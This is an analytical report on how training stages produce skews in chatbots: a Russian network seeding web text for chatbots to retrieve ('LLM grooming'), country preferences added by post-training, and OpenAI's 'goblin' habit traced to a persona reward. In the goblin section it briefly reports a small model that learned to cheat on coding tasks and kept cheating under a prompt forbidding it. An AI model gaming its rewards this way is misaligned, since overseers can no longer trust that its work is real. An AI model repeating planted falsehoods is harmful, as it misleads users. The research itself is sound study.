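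NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots tested on 15 of the network's false stories repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. The report popularised the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of false text so that AI systems will absorb it.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions through the chat interfaces, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four did both.

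They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a chatbot searches the web for a detail that only Pravda sites mention, those sites are what it will find. The number of links depended heavily on the type of question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
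| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

NewsGuard based all its questions on stories the network had spread, so its 33% figure measures how chatbots handle those stories, not how often users encounter Russian disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues add that the questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard's count included some answers that had flagged the claims as false.

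The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap between 33% and 5%, but not all of it. Ten of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions were also narrow, and five of those ten came from NewsGuard. The two audits also covered different chatbots and counted answers differently. Companies had more than six weeks between NewsGuard's report and the second audit to block the sites or correct the answers NewsGuard had criticised.

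Live web search is the other important factor. Some of NewsGuard's stories dated from as late as February 2025, only weeks before its report. A model whose training had ended earlier could have learned of them only by searching. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". A company can block a website from its search results in a day, but it cannot easily remove what a model learned in pretraining, which is the route that Waight and colleagues studied.

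Search does not explain every false answer. Nearly all the Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' audit came from Copilot, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Seventeen of those 21 contained no Pravda link. Those 17 answers may have come from other websites, from training data or from a model's tendency to accept a question's premise. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help narrow down the cause.

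The evidence also does not rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all types of question. But flooding the web with propaganda should work first on subjects that nobody else covers, so links would also appear mainly on those subjects if the network were creating or exploiting data voids on purpose. Lawfare likewise treats both accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation as real. The second audit shows that the network had little success in English on well-covered subjects, but it did not test the dozens of other languages in which the network publishes, some of which have far less competing text.

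UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports a later, informal check in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two claims that NewsGuard had tested, that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump and that President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, and offered links to fact-checks. The Truth Social question had already produced no Pravda links in April, according to Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). Better answers to these questions are weak evidence of the chatbots' general resistance, because publicity around NewsGuard's report may have filled the gap in coverage. Sadeghi, who co-wrote that report, has continued the research at the company Alethea. New rounds of testing will need claims that fact-checkers have not yet covered, along with ordinary questions about the war, to show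 how often users meet the network's stories.

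## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

To trace a skew to one stage of training, researchers need a version of the model that hasn't been through that stage. Some developers of open models publish the base model, which has had no post-training, alongside the post-trained version, which is usually labelled "instruct" or "chat". Both versions went through the same pretraining, so if they respond differently to the same test, post-training caused the difference.

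The test has to suit both versions, which is difficult because a base model continues text and has not learned to answer questions. Researchers often end the prompt so that the next token should be "A" or "B", then read the model's probabilities for those two tokens.

### Seven models before and after

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this method to find out where models get their preferences between countries. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes, such as cyber attacks and trade coercion. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. It says the incursion was deliberate, while the other country blames a navigation error. Bladon and Bent filled in the names with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries, and asked seven base models and their post-trained versions which country had acted more justifiably.

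A model might pick a country because of its position in the prompt or its role in the story. Bladon and Bent therefore varied which country was named first and whether that country was the aggressor or the defender. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China when asked which country acted more justifiably and its opponent when asked which acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 accounts for which the answer reversed in this way in at least 70% of model-language combinations. A looser cut-off of 50% kept 75 accounts and did not change the direction of the effects.

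The score is the average log-odds of choosing China:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country)), so odds = e^(log-odds).

A score of zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in English, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China. The post-trained version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The 95% interval for that score corresponds to odds between about 8 to 1 and 43 to 1. The odds rose by a factor of about 21 (e^3.06) between the two versions. The abstract's figure of 18 is the post-trained model's odds, not the change.

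The preference was hard to remove. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland".

### How general the pattern is

The other Chinese developers' models changed much less than Qwen, and one moved the other way:

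| Model | Developer | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven families shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. That conclusion overstates the Western results, because a model can move away from China without moving towards its developer's country. Mistral is French, but its post-trained model scored −1.46 on favourability to France when prompted in English.

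Six matches out of seven could also be luck. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six would match in 8 of the 128 possible outcomes. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles that chance, which gives p = 0.125. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032, but with only seven values this result depends heavily on individual families. Leaving out either GLM or Mistral, the two with the least reliable measurements, raises p to about 0.07 or 0.08.

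Some of the shifts may not reflect a change of preference. All the base models except GLM, whose base version behaved oddly, started slightly below zero, and post-training widened the differences between their scores for different countries. A model that only became more decisive would move further below zero while keeping the same preference. This could explain the shifts in the three Western models and Yi, but not in Qwen, which moved from just below zero to far above it. The study is therefore good evidence that Alibaba's post-training gave Qwen a preference for China on this test, but weak evidence that post-training generally favours the developer's country.

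### What a forced choice can miss

The log-odds compare the probabilities of A and B, even when the model is unlikely to give either answer. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two letters combined, and its post-trained version put 9% on them in English. In French, the post-trained model's share rose to 60%, and its favourability to France rose from −1.46 to +0.45. Bladon and Bent present this as an example of a prompt's language bringing out a preference for the developer's country, but the size of the shift is uncertain because the model was also more likely to answer A or B in French.

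Formatting habits caused similar problems. GLM's post-trained model began its answers with a line break, and Yi's often began with an opening bracket. Bladon and Bent added those characters to the prompt and read the next token. This correction changed Yi's apparent shift towards China into a shift away from it. After such corrections, 11 of the 14 models put at least 97% of their probability on A or B.

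A base model that reliably answers A or B may still have a preference that the test misses. A score near zero could mean that the model has no preference or that it chose letters without using the story. Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two letters, which shows that it followed the format but doesn't show that it used the story. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, a study of fact-checking, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) guarded against this problem by accepting a model only if it could tell true claims from false ones and trusted a poster less after two earlier false posts. Five of the 11 model families and sizes they tried during the project failed a check of this kind.

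GLM's base version raises a different doubt, because its preferences between countries varied far more than those of the other base models, and post-training reduced the variation instead of increasing it. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" was already trained on instruction data, which would make it a poor guide to the effects of pretraining alone. They could not check this, so they left GLM out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they still counted it among the six matching families.

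All 14 models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A preference in next-token probabilities also may not show in what users read. In a further test, where the post-trained models gave a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen chose China and its opponents almost equally often because it tended to pick whichever country was listed second. Its log-odds when choosing still favoured China, at +0.84. An auditor who could only count the answers would have found a preference for the second option and almost none for China.

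### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

A comparison of one base model with its post-trained version cannot show whether the same post-training would have had the same effect on a different base. A crossed design can. Researchers take two base models and two sets of fine-tuning data, and train all four combinations. Here is an invented example, with scores for some bias between −1 and 1:

| | Fine-tuning data 1 | Fine-tuning data 2 | Average |
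|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Base model B | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.21 | |

Changing the base model shifts the average score by 0.36, while changing the data shifts it by 0.10. The data matter slightly more for model A (0.12) than for model B (0.08). This difference is small enough that it makes sense to ask how much of the bias came from each source. If it were large, the effect of the data would depend heavily on the base model.

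In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

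The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and compared the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases 1.33. Models with the same fine-tuning data were on average 1.24 apart, and models with different data 1.28. Sharing a base therefore made models' biases more similar than sharing fine-tuning data did, although the groups overlapped considerably. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

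The experiment's design favoured pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the measured effect of "pretraining" also includes the effect of architecture. To save money, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Both choices may have limited what fine-tuning could change.

The fine-tuning data had much more influence on political stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat's ChatGPT conversations or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by one point and the probability of an answer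 supporting immigration by 15 points. Later training on human preferences changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually took similar stances.

A crossed design measures only the differences between the options it includes. If both fine-tuning datasets push a model the same way, the push appears in all four combinations, so comparing them cannot show that the data caused it. The comparison also cannot detect a slant that both base models share. The results of Itzhak and colleagues are therefore compatible with a large effect of post-training in general, which Bladon and Bent tried to measure.

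Pretraining can also influence post-training. Companies often post-train a chatbot using a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers and is usually built from a language model too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed with more data and largely disappeared after about 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models built from Qwen still differed from both. The starting models had already been through Meta's and Google's post-training, though the base versions showed the same contrast in their word probabilities.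 If a chatbot acquired values this way, comparing it before and after post-training would make them look like products of post-training, even if the reward model had learned them in pretraining.

### Slants already present in base models

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' policy stances with those in their training text. The researchers sampled documents from the public datasets behind three open model families and used AI classifiers to label the documents' political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.7 in one pretraining set to 6.3 in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. They then measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, in both the documents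 and the models' answers.

The OLMo 3 base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model's stances were already aligned with the data during pretraining. But each correlation is based on only eight policies, and the 95% interval for the base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not significant.

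The stances in different pretraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would correlate almost as well with another model's training data as with its own. The result fits the idea that models absorb political stances from pretraining text, but it cannot show that changing the text would change the stances.

Social stereotypes provide firmer evidence for an early origin. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints from the training of open models. They checked which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even during post-training. The test suits base models because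 it doesn't require them to answer questions. But a chatbot can give a stereotyped sentence a high probability and still not write it, so post-training may change the answers users get even if these scores stay stable.

Evidence from one study points to both pretraining and post-training as sources of a skew towards interventionist economic views. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the findings of economics papers on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model was 11.5 percentage points more accurate when the finding matched the interventionist view, and post-training widened the gap to 16.4 points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points. Both base models could do the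 task to some extent, getting about 45% of the contested questions right with four possible answers to each.

### One base model with two kinds of post-training

AlDahoul and Zaki asked whether models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They gave models claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and attributed each to an invented poster, such as a line cook or an accountant. The Llama 3.1 70B base model is available with Meta's post-training and with Tülu 3, a post-training recipe whose data and intermediate checkpoints are public. A third model, OLMo 2 32B, has a different base and a post-training recipe derived from Tülu 3.

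The table shows how much post-training changed each model's extra doubt of a group. Positive numbers mean the extra doubt increased. A change of 0.01 on this scale is about 0.4 percentage points when a model is undecided.

| Base model | Post-training | Doubt of lower-status posters, compared with higher-status | Doubt of Republican posters, compared with Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | −0.002 | +0.021 |
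| Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 | +0.021 | +0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.023 | −0.024 |

The change in doubt based on jobs varies with the post-training recipe, while the direction of the change based on party varies with the base model. Two biases in the same models can thus depend on different training stages, even when one team measures both with the same prompts. The party result is weaker because it comes from a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims.

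The job effect is under one percentage point, so AlDahoul and Zaki had to rule out the possibility that it was a meaningless change caused by training. Earlier in the project, training had shifted a model's reaction to a poster's favourite colour by as much as 0.029. They widened their error margins to allow for such drift, and the job effect was still distinguishable from zero in both models that used the Tülu recipe. In OLMo 2, it first appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

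Finding the training stage where the behaviour appeared did not reveal its cause. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. Identifying the responsible examples would require repeating the fine-tuning without the suspected ones.

### Reconciling the results with state media

Bladon and Bent's title seems to contradict Waight and colleagues, who traced favourable answers about China's government to state-written text in pretraining data. But the studies measured different behaviour and changed different things:

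| Study | Behaviour measured | Language of prompts | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues, Llama experiment | Descriptions of China's politics | Chinese, English and others | Different extra pretraining text, same post-training |
| Bladon and Bent | Who was justified in a dispute between countries | English, French, Chinese | Same pretraining, with and without post-training |
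| Itzhak and colleagues | Errors of judgement | English | Two base models, each with two sets of fine-tuning data |
| Ceron and colleagues | Support for eight policies | English | Stances in training data and in models' answers |
| AlDahoul and Zaki | Trust in the person making a claim | English | Base and post-trained versions, including two recipes on one base |

Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that pretraining text can create a slant that survives some post-training. Bladon and Bent's result for Qwen shows that post-training can create a preference that the same test did not find in the base model. The two results would conflict only if each team claimed to have found the only source, and the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* comes close to claiming this. The title's contrast between humans and data is also odd, since the examples that companies use in post-training are data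 too.

Prompt language explains more of the apparent conflict. All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81, when prompted in Chinese instead of English. Waight and colleagues' account predicts this for models that have had only pretraining. The evidence is modest, because the two largest shifts came from GLM and Mistral, the least reliable base models. Bladon and Bent had also asked for Chinese translations in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style may itself have prompted a more official point of view.

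Five of the seven post-trained models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the average difference between languages was not distinguishably larger than in the base models (p = 0.66). Qwen was less favourable in Chinese (+1.92) than in English (+2.91). On this test, the difference between languages seems to begin in pretraining, while Qwen's strong preference in English comes from post-training. An auditor who asks only whether a model is "pro-China" would not separate these two effects.

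The topics barely overlap either. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics where they expect Chinese developers' models to have the strongest preferences. A model could describe the Communist Party favourably because of articles in its pretraining data and still blame China for a border clash, or the reverse.

### From open models to a closed one

Outsiders don't have the base versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can only argue by analogy. Post-training produced a skew in open models, so it probably also produced the skew in a closed model that has been post-trained.

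The variation among open models shows how weak this argument is. Bladon and Bent's seven shifts towards the developer's side averaged 1.16, with a standard deviation of about 1.10. If an eighth family came from the same population, the 95% prediction interval for its shift would be

1.16 ± 2.45 × 1.10 × √(1 + 1/7), or about −1.7 to +4.0.

That range includes a large shift in either direction. Closed models are also not a random sample from the same population, because they are typically much larger and were trained differently. If we know only that a closed model was post-trained, we can say very little about which way it shifted.

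In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones, so the effect they had found with Tülu 3 did not carry over. They could not tell whether the companies' post-training had removed such a bias, never created it, or reduced a bias in the opposite direction, because each of these could produce the same answers.

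An open model's resemblance to a closed one can also mislead researchers if the open model was trained on the closed model's answers. The answers in WildChat came from ChatGPT, so a Llama model tuned on them learns some of ChatGPT's behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues think this is why their WildChat models became so neutral. If so, those models copied ChatGPT's neutrality and can't provide independent evidence of what caused it.

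The analogy would be stronger if the same skew appeared after post-training in many open model families, at several sizes, and with different recipes on the same base model. It would be stronger still if the open models came from the company that made the closed one. Google, for example, publishes base and post-trained versions of Gemma, though outsiders do not know how closely Gemma's post-training resembles Gemini's. In the job test, Llama 3.1 developed the skew under one recipe but not another, which is enough to rule out the general claim that post-training causes it. Evidence that the base model already had the skew, on a test it was shown to be capable of doing, would also count against post-training as the origin.

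A company could replace the analogy with a measurement without releasing any weights. It could let an auditor send the same prompts to the base model, each later checkpoint and the finished model, and report only the scores. The auditor would need to include questions with known answers to confirm that the base model could do the task. The auditor would also need to test the preference in written answers as well as in forced choices. This would locate the stage at which the skew appeared. Finding the responsible examples or rewards would still require the company's training records. OpenAI's staff had those records when they traced a habit of its GPT-5 models to a reward.

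## The goblin habit of OpenAI's GPT-5 models

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model had become oddly familiar with them. Staff checked its answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen several "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to count those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the words in metaphors. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

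The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed it in a thread called *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes complaints that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". In late April, people reading the published code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found an instruction telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026), a software developer, posted the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

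Word counts are a convenient measure of default behaviour because software can count a word exactly, without a judge to rate each answer, and the counts can be compared with those from the model's previous version. But a percentage rise does not show how common the word is. If "goblin" had appeared four times in every 10,000 answers, a 175% rise would bring it to 11. Counts from real traffic also depend on what users ask and how they react. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblin joke, and then saw goblins in every other turn of the conversation.

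### A habit concentrated in one setting

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

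Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

Responses with Nerdy therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as those without it. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

The ratio does not isolate the effect of the setting. People who chose Nerdy may have asked more about games and fantasy, and a few long joking conversations could have added many mentions. An audit study could remove these differences by sending the same prompts with the setting on and off. Even then, part of the gap would come directly from the system prompt, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words. Because the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, OpenAI's staff looked for a cause in its training.

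### The reward and how the habit spread

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that are rewarded highly, and OpenAI had used one reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

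OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, because no smaller number can produce 76.2%. If it was 21, the reward favoured creatures in 16 of them, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were, or whether the word itself raised them. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could explain the higher scores. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the answer, but it does not report having done so.

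The reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in those samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. This could happen if training added a fixed amount to the scores of these words in every context, because that multiplies a rare word's probability by almost the same factor everywhere. For example, adding 1 to the score of "goblin" would raise a probability of 1% to about 2.7%, and one of 0.01% to about 0.027%.

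OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained creature words, the model produced more such answers, and some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

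The parallel growth supports OpenAI's account, but something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward to rule that out, and it does not report doing so.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They fine-tuned copies of each model on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy, then counted goblins under that prompt and others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. After training with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

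A habit learned under a distinctive prompt therefore does not always spread. It spread much further when the model had first learned it without any system prompt:

| Goblin training | Answers mentioning goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 46.4% |
| With a specific system prompt (average of three) | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a specific one | 68.0% |

OpenAI reused answers containing creature words in general fine-tuning data, which could have had a similar effect. The comparison is imperfect because these small models learned the habit from examples, while OpenAI's learned it from a reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, a way of cheating it learned under one prompt spread almost completely. The model cheated in 50% of answers under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

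### What outsiders could have collected

Outsiders could have gathered some of the evidence that OpenAI used, but not the parts that point to a reward:

| Evidence | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Change in "goblin" counts between versions | Yes, with enough prompts and access to both versions |
| Difference between Nerdy and other settings | Yes, while ChatGPT offered the setting |
| Instruction not to mention creatures in Codex | Yes, OpenAI published it |
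| Nerdy's share of all responses and mentions | No, this requires ChatGPT's traffic |
| Scores from the Nerdy reward | No |
| Mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | No |
| Creature words in the fine-tuning data | No |

Organisations with their own traffic can sometimes measure a model's behaviour better than an individual tester can. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, also found evidence of the habit in its traffic.

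The Codex instruction showed that OpenAI knew about the habit, but it did not reveal the cause. Commenters on the post suggested that a tester had misunderstood "gremlin", an old engineering term for a mysterious fault, or that a language model had written the list of creatures. The instruction also made the habit harder to measure, because any mentions of goblins counted in Codex would be those that remained after OpenAI had tried to suppress them.

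*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tries to infer the cause of another habit, the use of em dashes, by comparing how often different models use them. In one of its comparisons, DeepSeek V3 used nearly 30 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and Llama used none. The paper argues that if pretraining alone were responsible, models trained on similar text would show similar rates, so post-training must determine how strong the habit becomes. This inference is reasonable, but it cannot identify the specific reward or dataset responsible, and the paper acknowledges that companies differ in many other ways.

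Outsiders can trace a model's habits much further when its training data is open. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a story cliché involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Why rare habits need many samples

The day after the Codex instruction began to circulate on X, *goblin mode 24 hours later* tested five GPT-5 models through the API, sending each prompt ten times. One prompt asked what the model would want to discuss if the conversation were about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of its ten answers.

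If a habit appears in a share p of answers, the chance of missing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that is still compatible with seeing nothing, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The rate is probably below 1% after 300 answers without a goblin, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is rough for ten answers, where the exact limit is 26%, so GPT-5.5 could have been mentioning goblins in a quarter of such conversations and still have produced none in the test.

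Detecting a change takes even more answers. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 0.1% of answers from one version and 0.275% from the next, a rise of 175%. An auditor would need about 9,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

An auditor who tests the right setting needs far fewer answers to detect the habit. If the word appeared in 0.05% of ordinary answers, an auditor would need about 6,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the Nerdy setting, at 78 times that rate, about 80 would be enough. But OpenAI had retired Nerdy in mid-March, weeks before the Codex instruction drew wide attention to the habit.

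The choice of prompts also matters. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. But in ChatGPT's traffic, creature words were more common with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, even excluding Nerdy. A one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, so this prompt measured a different behaviour from the one seen in traffic.

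The post treated the results as evidence against post-training as the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes triggered the goblin habit. But OpenAI's records pointed to post-training, though the guess about personas was close.

### What the explanation leaves open

Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, since around April 2025, months before GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says that the habit may have started earlier. An early start is consistent with the Nerdy reward strengthening the habit, because a reward can only strengthen something that the model already produces at least occasionally. But the reward explains the growth of the habit better than its origin.

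Pretraining text is a plausible source of the habit. A commenter on the LessWrong post quoted an early Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" gathers what the user types, and a Hacker News commenter pointed out that engineers often speak of "gremlins in the machine". A model imitating a playful programmer could have learned such metaphors from many texts, and nobody has shown which ones were responsible.

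OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures over, say, puns or science-fiction references. The Nerdy prompt told the model to acknowledge and enjoy the world's strangeness, so a scoring system built to encourage that style might reward mentions of goblins as a sign of it. Staff could investigate by scoring many versions of the same answer, each with a different kind of joke.

The further rise in GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with that model, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It may have learned the habit from earlier models' answers in its fine-tuning data, from the reward itself, or from both, and OpenAI's report does not distinguish between these possibilities. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Training one copy of the model with only the first change and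 another with only the second, then comparing them, would have shown how much each mattered.

The fall in mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy is also limited evidence that the reward caused the habit. Nerdy produced two thirds of all mentions, so removing it would cut the total by about two thirds whatever the cause.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A more general skew appears when users ask for something with many good answers, such as a slogan or a story. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum score.

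For 79% of model-prompt combinations, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different prompts, so they would have differed no matter how varied the models were.

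Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison. With 15 newer models, they found nearly the same average similarity within a model, 0.805. They then examined pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. This does not explain all of it, since the original study's same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

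Counting ideas directly also showed repetition. When asked for a metaphor about time, the newer models used a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline, so the evidence doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a baseline online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

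### Raters' preference for familiar text

Preference data for post-training come from raters who choose the better of two answers or score each one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that models lose variety partly because raters favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. They measured each answer's familiarity as its probability under an open base model. When this measure rose by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found an answer more helpful rose by 42% to 47%, depending on the base model.

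In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the test did not control for correctness, and better answers may also be more probable. In one of the datasets, the ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

Zhang and colleagues then derived what such a preference would do to a model. If several answers are equally good, ideal training on the ratings changes their probabilities like this:

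new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the weight raters give to familiarity, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, a small preference for familiarity changes these to 78%, 17% and 5%, making the most familiar joke the usual answer.

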